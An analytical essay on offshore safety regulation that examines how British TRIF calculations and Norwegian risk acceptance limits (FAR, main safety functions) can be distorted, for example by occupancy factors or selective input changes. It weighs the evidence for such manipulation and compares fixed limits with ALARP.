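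The refuge criterion may also have narrowed people's attention. Pape described the refuge calculation as concentrating on fire and explosion. Offshore installations can also capsize, break their moorings or collide with ships, but by 2001 companies had applied risk assessment to few marine operations. They relied instead on the rules of international shipping and of classification societies, the bodies that certify ships. HSE's *Marine risk assessment* encouraged them to use risk assessment more, especially the simpler qualitative and semi-quantitative methods. One possible reason for the gap is that the refuge calculations had given people the impression that risk assessment always meant a full QRA. This would be a drawback of attaching a prominent number to one type of accident, even when nobody is dishonest.

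### Scaling the result by days on board

A normally unattended installation is a platform that crews visit to do maintenance and other work but do not live on. Many have a temporary refuge because a fire can break out during a visit.

The companies in HSE's circular, or their consultants, first calculated the TRIF correctly, for a whole year. They then multiplied it by the share of the year when people were on board, but still quoted the result in the safety case as a frequency "per year". This could hide a TRIF in the intolerable region.

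Suppose a platform has a TRIF of 2 in 1,000 a year, twice the threshold, and crews occupy it for 30 days a year:

$$\frac{2}{1000} \times \frac{30}{365} = 0.00016$$

The safety case then shows 1.6 in 10,000 a year. A reader who compares this with 1 in 1,000 will conclude that the refuge passes with a wide margin.

The fewer days people spend on board, the more this method can hide. All frequencies in the table are per 1,000 years.

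| Days occupied per year | Figure quoted when the TRIF is 2 | Highest TRIF that still appears to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 365 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 0.49 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 0.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 37 |

If a refuge is occupied for 30 days a year, it could fail once in 82 years and would appear to meet a limit of once in 1,000 years. A company could also halve the quoted figure by cutting its visits from 30 days to 15, without improving the refuge.

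These changes are much bigger than an analyst can usually get from a different leak record or ignition model, and they require no judgement about physics. An inspector who knows to look for the occupancy factor can reverse it with a pocket calculator, which makes this one of the easiest distortions to correct.

### Why exposure time belongs in individual risk

Exposure time affects individual risk because a worker who is ashore cannot die in a fire on the platform. But TRIF describes the refuge, and its walls and dampers are equally strong whether or not anyone is aboard.

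The two measures fit together if each is used for its own purpose. Take the same platform, and suppose that half of the people in the refuge die if it fails. A worker who is present on all 30 days has an annual risk of death from refuge failure of

$$\frac{2}{1000} \times \frac{30}{365} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.000082,$$

or about 1 in 12,000. The short visits have brought the worker's risk down, as they should. But if an analyst takes the already reduced figure from the safety case, believes the label "per year" and multiplies by 30/365 again, the result is about 1 in 150,000. The mislabelled TRIF has then made the individual risk wrong by a factor of twelve.

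Scaling each platform separately also hides the total risk to a crew that looks after several of them. A maintenance team might spend 30 days a year on each of six such platforms. The figure in each safety case would be 1.6 in 10,000, but the team would spend 180 days a year on the platforms, and the chance that a refuge fails during a year while the team is on board would be about 1 in 1,000. That is about the same risk as spending half the year on one platform with the same TRIF.

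Another weak assumption in the calculation is that accidents are spread evenly over the year. Crews visit an unattended platform to open, repair and restart equipment, and this work can cause accidents. Hurst and colleagues linked about a third of the ignitions in their onshore records to the planning and conduct of construction, maintenance, operations and emergency response. If half of the refuge failures on the example platform began during the 30 days of visits, the frequency of failure with people on board would be 1 in 1,000 a year, six times the quoted figure.

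A company could still reasonably argue that a platform with people on it for 30 days a year does not need the same protection as one where 100 people sleep every night. The draft guidance allowed that argument. Pape wrote that companies could show part or all of a refuge to be unnecessary if they achieved a similar standard of safety by other means, although HSE would accept this only in special cases. Multiplying by occupancy gave a company much the same relief without having to state its reasons, as this route required.

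### What HSE told its inspectors to do

Under HSE's circular, an inspector who finds the occupancy factor in a TRIF calculation should look at the TRIF without it. If that figure is at or near 1 in 1,000 a year, the inspector should ask the company to review the TRIF calculation, the definition of the refuge, its structure and the philosophy behind its protection. The company should then identify measures to reduce the risk, and carry them out as appropriate, until the risk of impairment is ALARP. Inspectors can ask HSE's specialists in fire, explosion and risk assessment for help.

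The company may also recalculate the risk using less conservative assumptions if it documents and justifies every change in a revised safety case. This rule puts the burden of proof on the company and creates a written record that an inspector can challenge, but it does little to prevent the company from adjusting assumptions selectively.

The instruction to review the definition of the refuge could also raise or lower the TRIF. A company might discover that it had forgotten an escape route that passes close to the process equipment, and correcting this would raise the TRIF. It might equally find a narrower definition under which fewer accidents count as failures, which would lower it. The circular leaves the inspector to judge whether the company has improved the protection or only changed the definition.

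HSE treated use of the factor as a fault in the safety case that the company should correct, and prescribed no penalty for it. This was sensible if most of the companies were confused, but lenient otherwise.

### Mistake or manipulation?

The circular is good evidence that the practice existed. HSE was responsible for accepting the safety cases, it referred to companies and consultants in the plural, and it considered the problem common enough to instruct its inspectors about it. The industry had also had time to learn what a TRIF was, because the circular cites the Safety Case Regulations of 2005, which means HSE wrote it at least twelve years after the first regulations came into force in 1993.

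However, the circular doesn't give the number of companies involved. Operators submitted around 250 safety cases in the first two years or so of the regime, and "some" of the companies with unattended platforms could mean three or thirty. HSE wrote that the factor *can* mask an intolerable TRIF, but it did not report how many of the platforms were actually above the threshold or connect the practice with any death or injury.

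The motive is just as unclear. An innocent explanation is plausible, because the same analysts calculate individual risk, where the occupancy factor is correct, and could easily have carried it over to the TRIF calculation. Their result is a legitimate measure of the yearly frequency of refuge failures with people on board, provided that accidents are spread evenly over the year. The mistake was to label it TRIF and compare it with a threshold meant for something else. Much of the early discussion was about large platforms, such as those Hurst and colleagues described with 100 to 200 people or more, so an analyst working on a small unattended platform may honestly have thought that the criterion needed adapting.

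The factor is a share of the year, which can never be more than one, so anyone who applied it, for whatever reason, would have got a lower figure. The fact that the error always helped the company is therefore not evidence of intent. It is also unclear who decided to apply the factor. A consultant may have done so without the company noticing, which is the kind of distance between a company and its own QRA that Pape had warned about.

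If some companies did use the factor deliberately, making limits less formal may not prevent manipulation. HSE's number was a customary threshold that inspectors treated with some flexibility, but a company would still have gained from appearing to be well below it, since that spared it a review and possibly expensive changes to the refuge. However, the circular cannot show that the threshold caused the practice, because there is no comparison with similar platforms that had no threshold.

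HSE's wider work on bad risk assessments has the same limitation. The Health and Safety Laboratory prepared *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* for the regulator. According to HSE, the researchers compiled the 26 case studies, searched the literature for published critiques, and summarised how different HSE divisions evaluate risk assessments. The case studies confirm that the regulator had met poor practice beyond refuge calculations. But they were chosen to teach people to recognise pitfalls, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies follow these poor practices or how many do so on purpose.

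The safety cases could help show whether companies applied the occupancy factor out of confusion or to meet the limit. A researcher would need the TRIF for each unattended platform before and after the factor was applied, and a list of the platforms for which analysts left it out. If companies applied the factor to all their unattended platforms, including those with a TRIF far below 1 in 1,000, they were probably following a mistaken habit. If they applied it mainly to platforms that would otherwise have failed, confusion would be a much less convincing explanation.

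## Are the Norwegian limits tight enough to tempt anyone?

An analyst has a reason to adjust a calculation only if the limit is close enough to the calculated risk to affect whether the design passes. A company whose platform's calculated risk is a tenth of the limit gains nothing by lowering the result further. Most of the limits that Norwegian companies set for the risk to people are this loose. The state's limit for main safety functions is tighter, and engineers modify platforms because of it.

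### A limit far above the predicted risk

Besides the usual average FAR limit of 10, Norwegian operators set a higher limit for the most exposed group of workers. Vinnem reported in 2021 that most companies allowed 20 and one allowed 25. For somebody who spends 2,920 hours a year offshore, these limits correspond to individual risks of about 5.8 and 7.3 in 10,000 a year, not far below the British ceiling of 1 in 1,000. By 2021, the companies had not changed the average limit for more than 20 years.

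Vinnem tried to show what a FAR of 10 means in deaths. People spent about 55.5 million hours on Norwegian production installations in 2020, and he wrote that the limit corresponds to roughly one death every two years. The arithmetic gives a much higher figure:

$$\frac{10}{100{,}000{,}000} \times 55{,}500{,}000 \approx 5.5 \text{ deaths per year}$$

One death every two years would be a FAR of about 0.9, so he may have misplaced a decimal point. The correct figure strengthens his argument, because it makes the limit look even looser.

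The accident record is far better than the limit requires. Production installations had two fatal accidents from 2001 to 2020, the last on Oseberg B in 2009. In the 20 years before that, 13 people died. At a FAR of 10, with annual hours at the 2020 level, about 111 people would have died in 20 years.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. If each of the two accidents killed one person, the measured FAR for the period is about 0.2. A single disaster with 100 deaths would have raised it to about 9, but by 2021 Norway had gone more than 35 years without a fatal major accident offshore.

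Vinnem therefore also uses a prediction that includes major accidents. Using statistics up to 2017, he and Willy Røed had predicted a FAR of a little over 1 for production installations and a little over 2 for mobile drilling rigs. If they are right, the calculated risk of a typical production platform could be about eight times as high and still be within the limit. Vinnem concludes that the limit has little or no influence on the design and operation of conventional platforms.

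The prediction is an average, and the risk on an old or crowded platform may be well above it. The limit for the most exposed workers may also be tighter in practice than the average limit, but Vinnem gives no predicted FAR for that group.

The limit may also have been binding in the past. Vinnem estimates that the risk was at least ten times higher some 30 years earlier, when the authorities drew up the requirements. A typical platform would then have had a FAR of around 10 or more, so its analysts could have been tempted to manipulate the analysis to meet a limit that no longer constrains them.

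Platforms without a permanent crew could make the limit binding again. Norwegian companies have installed a few unmanned wellhead platforms with very few safety systems. Crews visit them a handful of times a year from a ship with a gangway. Vinnem expects unmanned production platforms to follow. Short visits don't dilute an hourly measure like the FAR the way British companies diluted the TRIF. A platform with little fire protection could exceed a FAR of 10 during a visit, even though a worker who is there only a few days a year has a low individual risk.

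Vinnem writes that companies already seem to be arguing that a higher risk is tolerable on unmanned platforms because visits are short. He objects that a crew that only travels between such platforms would face the higher risk all the time. In *Assessment of risk tolerance for future autonomous offshore installations* (2021), he analysed a fictitious unmanned platform with three levels of safety equipment. He concluded that no applicable limits existed for such platforms and that the limits for manned ones were unsuitable. Without applicable limits, a company can choose the risk measure that suits its design, which is easier than adjusting the inputs.

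### Analyses that confirm a pass

Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues (2020) agree with Vinnem that the limits are loose. In *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* ("Use of risk acceptance criteria"), the Proactima report that he criticised, they concluded that the criteria are mostly trivial to meet. The regulator had suspected this before it commissioned the work. It noted in its invitation to tender that many analyses were done for comparison with the criteria, although the results were clearly far inside them. Companies and authorities nevertheless pay most attention to whether a platform meets the criteria, so analysts often spend their effort verifying an obvious pass when they could be finding out what might go wrong and which design would be safer.

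Timing makes this worse. A consultancy usually calculates the risk while a separate engineering contractor designs the platform. The contractor and then the operator must approve the analysis, and by then the project team may already have made the decisions it was meant to inform. Abrahamsen and colleagues report that this has improved, because risk analysts now more often work inside the design team.

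An industry working group had similarly found in 2015 that the models had become so detailed that they needed information which did not yet exist when the main decisions were made. Each project also analysed nearly everything from scratch, even where the industry had decades of experience with the same kind of equipment.

This evidence comes from practitioners' experience, and nobody counted how many analyses passed or by how much. Oil companies would save money on simpler analyses, and according to Vinnem, several of the Proactima authors had argued for years for a regime without mandatory limits. Vinnem opposes that reform but agrees with them that the limits for personnel are too loose to matter and that companies make too little use of the analyses to understand how accidents happen. The two reports are not fully independent, because Røed made the FAR prediction with Vinnem and is also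 one of the Proactima authors.

When Abrahamsen and colleagues describe experience on the Norwegian shelf, they give no example of an analyst changing an assumption to pass. They do warn that, as is known from quality management, numeric criteria often lead to unfortunate adaptations, meaning that people concentrate on meeting the criterion and neglect everything else. This is a real drawback of a fixed number, but it doesn't require anyone to adjust an input, and it can happen even on a platform that passes by a factor of eight.

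### The limit that shapes new platforms

Norway's Facilities Regulations contain a number that the companies did not choose. On a permanently manned installation, five main safety functions must survive an accident:

- keeping the accident from spreading to people outside its immediate vicinity
- the load-bearing capacity of the main structure
- protection of the rooms from which people fight the accident
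- protection of the installation's safe areas
- at least one escape route from every area where people may be.

Engineers must design the installation so that no accidental or natural load with an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 or more destroys any of these functions. Vinnem writes that the state's criteria for such loads have for many years been, in practice, the strictest for new production facilities. Abrahamsen and colleagues likewise found that this criterion influences design more than the other numeric criteria do, although codes and standards settle much of the design.

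The criterion works differently from a limit on FAR, because engineers use it to calculate how strong the platform has to be. Take an invented module in which explosions exceed a pressure of $p$ bar with a yearly frequency of

$$F(p) = 0.001 \times e^{-p/0.2}$$

The frequency falls to 1 in 10,000 at $p = 0.2 \times \ln 10$, or 0.46 bar, so a wall that protects an escape route must withstand that pressure. If the analysts then halve the ignition probability, $F(p)$ halves at every pressure and the wall needs to withstand only 0.32 bar, which is 30% less.

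An analyst gains nothing by reducing a result from 1.2 to 0.9 when the FAR limit is 10, but any reduction in a design load can save steel, whatever the initial result. The incentive to choose low inputs therefore exists on every new platform engineered to a design load, not only on those that would otherwise exceed a limit.

Analysts also have the most freedom when they assess explosions. Abrahamsen and colleagues point out that engineers have long records of waves and other natural loads, even if climate change makes the past a less certain guide. For explosions, they rely on simulation models developed from experiments. Norwegian practice avoids part of the problem for process fires by requiring a platform to withstand the worst credible fire, assuming that isolation and shutdown work. Engineers often can't design for explosions this way, because no practical structure would survive the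 worst one physically possible. Somebody then has to use the calculated frequencies to decide which explosions are too improbable to design for.

The wording of the rule leaves more room for choice. The regulations require each company to define the main safety functions unambiguously for its own installation, but Abrahamsen and colleagues report that no objective interpretation exists and that the definitions have caused much discussion. If a fire blocks a walkway for ten minutes, for example, whether the escape route has been lost depends on how long people need it and whether there is another way round. It is unclear how to apply the functions to unmanned platforms at all.

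Their example of fire protection for risers, the pipes that carry oil and gas up from the seabed, shows how a small difference can decide whether a platform is acceptable. Analysts multiply the historical leak frequency for one riser by the estimated probability that a leak will destroy a main safety function, and then by the number of risers. Without fireproofing against burning oil or gas on the sea, a platform with six risers stays within the limit of 1 in 10,000, but a seventh riser puts it over.

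In an invented example, each riser contributes 0.15 in 10,000 a year to the risk, so six risers add up to 0.90 in 10,000 and seven to 1.05. Seven risers exceed the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the company must pay for fireproofing. But if its analysts can justify a leak frequency 5% lower, the total falls just below the limit and the company doesn't have to. Any leak frequency estimated from historical records is uncertain by more than 5%.

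Abrahamsen and colleagues use the riser story to make a different complaint, that managers should be asking whether they accept that a fire could spread from one riser to the next and cut some people off from the lifeboats. The calculation hides this question, so the managers leave the answer to the analyst's assumptions and choice of method. The analyst can then affect an expensive decision without any manager noticing, whether or not anyone intends it.

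A binding limit can also lead to a less safe platform design even when the analysis is honest. Every extra shut-off valve is another place where gas can leak, so it raises the leak frequency in a standard QRA. But extra valves can also make maintenance safer, because crews have fewer steps to perform in the right order when isolating equipment. Abrahamsen and colleagues say that this benefit rarely shows up in comparisons with the criteria. A designer close to the limit could therefore remove valves to lower the calculated risk and increase the real risk as a result.

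### Do analysts rework results near the limit?

The best description of how the criterion works inside a project comes from a talk that Linda Fløttum, a principal safety adviser at the consultancy Safetec, gave at a seminar on acceptance criteria in November 2021. *Erfaringer med akseptkriterier i engineering* ("Experience with acceptance criteria in engineering") (Fløttum, 2021) mainly covers the limit for main safety functions and follows a project from the first sketches to the detailed drawings.

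Early on, safety measures are generally cheap, and most of the useful advice from a risk analysis doesn't depend on the criterion. Analysts can compare two layouts or improve the escape routes without it. But the criterion can determine whether the platform needs an escape tunnel, or whether the explosion risk is so high that the company must change the whole concept.

In the next phase, the engineers fix the design loads, above all for explosions, and list the measures that the project must include. Fløttum sees a difficulty in specifying these loads from uncertain information. Later, during detailed design, the criterion gives the engineers a margin for making changes. She also suggests, with a question mark, that the criterion counteracts pressure to cut costs, which has been strong since 2014.

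Abrahamsen and colleagues have seen that counterweight in practice. Project teams are under pressure to save on construction, even when this makes the platform worse to operate. Safety engineers in the team then argue for a robust design by warning that the result of the later explosion analysis might otherwise exceed 1 in 10,000. The fear of failing leads to a safer platform before anyone has calculated the result. Supporters of a fixed number hope for this effect, but it works only if the team believes that a bad result would be hard to change.

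Fløttum listed two problems in the detailed design phase that are relevant to manipulation: analysts redo the risk analysis many times without affecting the design, and they have to deal with changes of method and uncertain inputs.

A suspicious reader could take this as a description of selective adjustment. By this stage the explosion walls may already be on order. If a new calculation gives a higher load, the company can either strengthen the walls at great expense or ask the analysts to recheck their inputs. If the revised load is below the old one, the design stays the same and the recalculation is just another iteration of the analysis.

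But honest work would also involve repeated analyses, because engineers move equipment and reroute pipes throughout detailed design, and somebody has to check that each change stays within the margin. If the original margin was generous, dozens of checks may confirm it. Fløttum complained that the iterations were of little use, but she did not say that anyone reworked results to pass. She thought that projects could do useful analyses even with acceptance criteria if they paid less attention to them and specified robust design loads.

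An investigator would have to know what prompted each recalculation to learn which explanation is right. A log might show whether most of them followed a change in the drawings or a bad result with no change in the drawings.

Vinnem comes closer to an accusation, citing a few examples of decisions that companies probably made for economic reasons but presented as decisions about risk. He doesn't identify the decisions or say whether anyone altered a calculation. A company can disguise an economic decision just by choosing which arguments to present, so his remark is weak evidence that analysts adjust inputs to get under a limit.

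### A weak limit is a different failure from a manipulated result

Nobody needs to adjust a result that passes anyway, so ineffective limits and rigged analyses are problems that largely exclude each other. Critics of Norwegian practice can miss this and treat evidence of the first as evidence of the second. The two problems also need different remedies, since stricter checks on the inputs would not fix a FAR limit of 10, and lowering that limit would not make analysts choose inputs more honestly.

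A lower limit could even lead to less honest analyses. Suppose the calculated FARs of Norwegian platforms follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.2, and about two thirds of them are within a factor of 1.8 of the median. With a limit of 10, about one platform in 5,000 would fail. With a limit of 2, about one in five would fail, and their operators would have to choose between improving the platform and revising the analysis. Some would improve the platform, which is the reason for having a tighter limit.

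The loose limits on FAR are therefore poor evidence that analysts don't manipulate risk analyses. Analysts have had little reason to manipulate this one measure in recent decades, but they may behave differently when a number affects the cost of a wall.

### Looking for results just below the limit

Researchers could test for manipulation by collecting many calculated results and plotting how far each lies from its limit. If the limit has no influence, about as many results should fall just below it as just above. If companies push results down until they pass, the plot will show too many just below the limit, which economists call bunching, and a gap just above.

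Suppose that 20 first-draft results lie within a fifth of the limit, and 17 of them are below it. If each were equally likely to fall on either side, 17 or more would be below the limit about once in 800 times. A few platforms could therefore be enough to show that the limit affects the results.

Vinnem and Fløttum give no such distribution, and Abrahamsen and colleagues describe practice from experience without counting results. So their accounts can't show whether manipulation happens near the 1 in 10,000 limit, or how common it is.

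Final reports would be the easiest data to collect, but honest companies that improve their platforms until they pass would also produce results clustered at the limit. Designing for explosion loads can also put results there. In the invented module, the engineers design the wall for exactly the pressure that explosions exceed once in 10,000 years, so the calculated frequency of losing the wall is necessarily 1 in 10,000 per year. A cluster of such results would show only that the engineers had followed the rule without adding a margin.

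Researchers would therefore need the earlier drafts and drawings to separate revised assumptions from physical changes. They could then compare platforms whose first result was slightly above the limit with those whose first result was slightly below it. Chance errors should be about the same in both groups. If revised assumptions lowered the results in the first group but not in the second, the limit must have prompted the revisions.

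Even this would not prove bias, because analysts may honestly start with cautious inputs and refine them only when a platform fails. A second team could check for bias by repeating a sample of the final analyses with its own best estimates, without knowing the first team's results. If the refinements only removed excessive caution, the two teams' results should be about the same on average. If the first team revised selectively, the second team's risk estimates would tend to be higher, and many of the platforms that had narrowly passed would fail.

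The material for such a comparison exists, since Lloyd's Register has already used Norwegian QRAs for its leak data, and consultancies presumably keep at least some of their drafts. But the companies that own the drafts have little to gain from the comparison, so the regulator would probably have to ask for the drafts.

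## Would dropping the limits remove the temptation?

Without a limit, a company would gain nothing by moving a result from just above a number to just below it. But it would still have to decide which safety measures to pay for, and would justify many of those decisions with its own calculations. Since two researchers proposed dropping the limits in 2005, Norwegian specialists have argued about whether this would be an improvement. One of the two researchers now advises against it.

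### The case for managing without limits

By 2005, companies on the Norwegian shelf had used upper risk limits for more than 20 years, and the common view was that a risk analysis made little sense without one. In *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, Aven and Vinnem (2005) disagreed and described a regime with no limits. They believed that companies would do better to choose safety measures by cost-effectiveness, broadly defined. This regime would resemble the British ALARP duty, although they did not propose to copy British practice directly.

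Analysts had worked without limits before. Vinnem describes the QRA of the Statfjord A platform, published in May 1980, as the world's first for a petroleum installation. It took 8,000 to 10,000 hours, and the analysts drew conclusions about how to reduce the risk without using any limit.

The argument from cost-effectiveness is that, when money is short, a limit can direct it to measures that save fewer lives. Suppose a company can spend £1 million on safety. Platform A is slightly above the limit, and a £1 million fire wall would bring it below and save an expected 0.1 lives over the platform's lifetime. Platform B is well below the limit, but better escape routes there would cost the same and save an expected 0.3 lives. The limit forces the company to build the wall. Abrahamsen and colleagues warn that a limit can displace other safety investments in this way and may then reduce safety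 overall.

The people on platform A could reasonably object to the alternative, because they would keep bearing the higher risk so that others could be safer. A limit guarantees each group of workers a certain level of protection, while maximizing the total expected lives saved does not.

Abrahamsen and colleagues, who include Aven, also criticise how limits affect decisions. A number that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk looks like a final answer, so managers tend to apply it mechanically. They may then skip reviewing what the analysis left out and whether other considerations matter more.

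A fixed limit doesn't account for how much the analysts know. Two platforms might both have a calculated FAR of 6, one based on decades of leak records from similar equipment and the other on guesses about how a new type of process module would behave. Both would meet a limit of 10 by the same margin, although the second result could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

Abrahamsen and colleagues therefore want the method to depend on how much is known. For familiar equipment, companies can follow specific technical requirements that have worked in the past, and check qualitatively for surprises. For new technology, they should gather more knowledge and build in robustness, because they would learn little from a calculated probability. The researchers think quantitative limits could be useful only between these extremes, where knowledge is fairly strong but the problem is not routine.

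Vinnem finds this too sweeping. New designs often combine known components in a new way, so analysts have failure data for the parts. They can also leave a larger margin to the limit or make especially cautious assumptions. When they compare two designs, some of the uncertainty cancels out because it affects both.

When data are scarce, an analyst can defend a wider range of inputs, which makes it easier to choose ones that bring the estimated risk within a limit. But scarce data also make a general claim that a design is safe enough easier to defend and harder to refute.

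### What the critics say about manipulation

Few critics of limits accuse anyone of manipulating the numbers. Aven and Vinnem argued for a regime without limits on grounds of cost-effectiveness. The "unfortunate adaptations" that Abrahamsen and colleagues warn of can happen without anyone adjusting an input.

The closest thing to an accusation of manipulation is in a follow-up report for the regulator, *Risikoakseptkriterier* ("Risk acceptance criteria"). In it, Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023) warn that increasingly strict limits could lead to a "game" about numbers instead of real improvements. They are predicting what could happen under a regime that Norway does not have, and they give no example of such a game.

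Vinnem uses the word "manipulation" much more directly, but to argue for keeping limits. He expects a regime with only very general requirements to be less transparent and to give companies more room to manipulate their arguments for one development option over another. He also thinks it is important to restrict manipulation that nobody can detect.

He worries about arguments, whereas selective adjustment concerns calculations. An inspector can compare a leak frequency with the records, or a fire wall in the model with the one on the platform. A manager's judgement that a design is "robust" is much harder to check. Dropping the limits could therefore weaken one motive for distorting an analysis but make other distortions harder to find, though nobody has measured either effect.

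### Why a company chooses a weak limit

Aven has also argued that if there are to be limits, companies should not set them. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) challenged the Norwegian rule that operators must set them. Their argument uses expected utility theory, which ranks choices by how good or bad each outcome would be for the decision-maker, weighted by its probability. An operator that bears only part of the losses from an accident, while the rest fall on others (a negative externality), will give accidents less weight than society does.

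A simplified example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a company can reduce the yearly probability $p$ of a disaster by spending more on safety, and each extra £200,000 a year divides the probability by about 2.7. If a disaster costs $L$ pounds, the sum of safety spending and expected losses is lowest at

$$p = \frac{200{,}000}{L}$$

If the disaster costs society £2 billion in total, the best probability for society is 1 in 10,000 a year. If the company bears only half of that cost, its best probability is 1 in 5,000 a year. A company that fears a ruinous loss would spend more on reducing the risk, but it would still ignore others' losses.

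Those losses can be very large. Vinnem expects that a serious blowout in the Barents Sea or the northern Norwegian Sea that brought oil ashore could make it politically possible to restrict the whole industry or even close it within a few years. The company that caused the blowout would bear only part of the loss.

A company also has a reason to set its limit well above the risk it aims for. It must meet the limit whatever the cost, and it has to choose the limit before it knows which designs that will rule out. Abrahamsen and colleagues conclude that a weak limit is the right business choice. They even suggest that an operator that kept tightening its own limits would raise doubts about whether it was run rationally. These incentives explain, without assuming bad faith, why the FAR limits have stayed so far above the actual risk.

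They are not confident that the state would do much better. It also cannot foresee everything that an ambitious limit would rule out, so they expect it to settle for a fairly weak one. Stein Haugen, a professor and chief adviser at the consultancy Safetec, disputes this in *Refleksjoner fra en praktiker i akademia* ("Reflections from a practitioner in academia"), a talk at the regulator's 2021 seminar on the criteria (Haugen, 2021). He points to the Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection, which oversees major hazards on land and has set risk limits that he does not consider too lenient.

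### What a number gives the regulator

The main argument for limits is that they make companies accountable. If a company sets a FAR limit of 10 and its analysis gives 12, anybody can see that the design exceeds the company's own limit. But if the company has only promised that the risk will be "sufficiently low", an inspector who disagrees must first establish what that means.

Vinnem has seen how hard this is for a regulator. He writes that disagreeing with the outcome of a general assessment is easy, but showing where in the assessment the disagreement lies is much more demanding. The regulator would need a lot of staff time to form an independent opinion of every case. Companies would find its decisions difficult to predict, and the regulator would struggle to treat them equally.

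Abrahamsen and colleagues also give arguments for limits. A limit keeps a minimum level of protection out of bargaining over costs, and can stop managers from sacrificing safety to short-term interests. It applies the same standard to every decision, and helps in large projects, where many contractors each build a part and need to know what their part must achieve.

But they think a numeric limit is less clear than it looks. People dispute what counts as losing a main safety function, and the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year does not specify which interpretation of probability applies. They also call it fairly meaningless for a regulator to check a result against a limit without examining the assumptions. Numeric limits are convenient for both sides, because the company can show that it has passed and the regulator can point to the pass. But if nobody has examined the analysis, the limit gives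 only an appearance of accountability.

That is a good reason to examine the assumptions, but not in itself a reason to drop the number. Haugen makes this point about the 2020 report as a whole. He says that many of the weaknesses it describes apply to risk management in general, and that showing limits are unnecessary does not show they are useless. He agrees that limits alone, without a duty to improve or a management system, would be a poor solution.

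An expert group that reviewed the safety rules for the Norwegian labour ministry in 2013 also wanted to strengthen the system. Vinnem, a member of the group, quotes its summary, in which the group asks whether major accident risk is the regime's Achilles heel. The group found that neither the rules nor the regulator's practice provided for explicit approval of risk analyses or gave them a central place in supervision. It recommended that the authorities put considerably more emphasis on how companies implement acceptance criteria, risk analyses and risk reduction. It acknowledged that the regulator might need more staff and expertise to do this.

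The group's concern applies to any regime. If nobody outside the company examines an analysis closely, the company can easily meet a limit by adjusting assumptions, and can just as easily meet a general duty by choosing its arguments.

Haugen thinks the accident record cannot settle whether limits help. Norwegian offshore safety improved greatly in the 40 years after the first numeric criterion in 1981, but so many other things changed that nobody can isolate the criterion's effect. Researchers cannot randomly assign limits to some platforms and not others, and other countries and industries are too different to serve as a control group. He concludes that the choice of regime will probably depend more on belief than on facts.

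Haugen's comparison with road building shows why results there may not carry over to the oil industry. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration does not use acceptance criteria and believes its processes are better without them, partly because people might otherwise concentrate on the criterion and forget to improve. Haugen trusts the agency to balance safety and efficient transport because it looks after both on behalf of society. An oil company differs because others bear part of the cost of its accidents.

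### Why Vinnem changed his advice

In 2021, Vinnem ranked four ways of changing the Norwegian rules and advised against only one, replacing the limits with ALARP. He and Aven had argued for that replacement again in a 2007 book because they thought it would reduce risk more for the same money. He now explains that the proposal reflected conditions at the time, when a few large operators dominated the shelf and were quite willing to pay extra for safety.

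He describes an industry that had changed a lot since then. In 2005 Norway began refunding exploration costs to attract new companies, and by 2021 most operators on the shelf had arrived after 2005. Many of these newcomers were small or medium-sized, and he found them less willing to contribute to joint work on standards and safety. The oil price also collapsed, from about $120 a barrel in 2013–14 to a low near $20. Companies cut costs sharply and, unlike after earlier price falls, stayed focused on them. The older operators also became leaner and often no longer had broad teams of specialists.

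He also argues that the general duties to reduce risk further and to improve continuously have a poor record. Without the limits, risk control would depend entirely on these duties. He thinks advocates of dropping the limits have not explained why the duties would then work better, particularly with more cost-conscious companies.

He also thinks that if the regulator removed limits that had been prominent for 40 years, the industry, politicians and the public would conclude that it had become weaker, whatever explanation it gave. A 2018 white paper and a 2019 report by Norway's Auditor General had already called for the regulator to react more firmly. He expects the industry to welcome the change because it would give companies more freedom.

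These are mostly the judgements of an experienced observer, without measurements of how attitudes have changed. His position also has some tension, because he believes the existing limits for personnel have almost no influence on conventional platforms, which implies that dropping them there would do little harm. He accepts this for existing platforms, where he thinks little would change if companies kept only the design criteria for main safety functions and natural loads. But he wants the regulator to remain able to tighten the limits and to apply clear ones to new designs such as unmanned production platforms.

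Vinnem's first choice was therefore to extend the rules. Before developing a field, an operator must submit a plan for development and operation, the only document in the process that the authorities formally approve. He would require the plan to state the operator's risk limits, the reasons for them and the principles for updating them. If the regulator found the limits too lenient, it could refuse approval. He admits that the regulator would have to become more active, because its comments on two such plans he had studied were very brief and mentioned none of the uncertainties in the designs.

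This would give a company less freedom to choose a generous limit, but it wouldn't affect how the company calculates its risk. A tighter limit would also give the company more reason to adjust the analysis.

Haugen shares the concern about timing. He hypothesizes that Norwegian companies have behaved well because the state could punish a poor safety record when it awarded new exploration licences, which threatened a company's future in the country. In terms of the example above, this threat raised the share of an accident's cost that fell on the company. The threat weakens as interest in new licences declines and more fields pass to companies that only run them for their last years. He asks whether it is wise to remove requirements just before such a change.

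### ALARP calculations can be bent too

Britain is a poor test of a regime without limits because it combines ALARP with an upper limit on risk. If Norway dropped its limits, it would also be relying on ALARP without Britain's stricter documentation rules and, as Vinnem points out, without the firm legal basis that British courts have given the principle.

Suppose a company applies ALARP by calculation, using HSE's figures of £1 million for a life and a minimum factor of six for gross disproportion. It should pay up to £150,000 for a measure that would save 0.001 lives a year for 25 years. If the measure costs £100,000, the company has to install it.

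Now the analysts revise their inputs. They lower the leak frequency by 15%, the ignition probability by 15% and the probability of escalation by 10%. The expected saving falls by 35%, and the most the company should pay falls with it:

$$150{,}000 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \times 0.9 \approx 97{,}500$$

The measure now costs slightly too much, so the company can leave it out. The same adjustments can bring a refuge under a TRIF limit. The company can also raise the estimated cost or assume that the field will close sooner.

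In one respect, ALARP gives analysts more opportunities to manipulate an analysis than a loose limit does. Each safety measure has its own pass mark, and a platform may have dozens of measures whose cost is close to it. Each wrong answer matters less, because it affects only one measure and does not let an unsafe platform through, but the errors add up if they all go in the same direction.

A company can also avoid a measure without changing any numbers, by leaving it off the list of measures to consider. Abrahamsen and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of ALARP, which works only if somebody in the company wants to find improvements. They ask how a regulator could tell whether a company has identified enough measures, and the right ones. An inspector can at least recalculate a suspicious leak frequency, but has no record of a measure that nobody wrote down.

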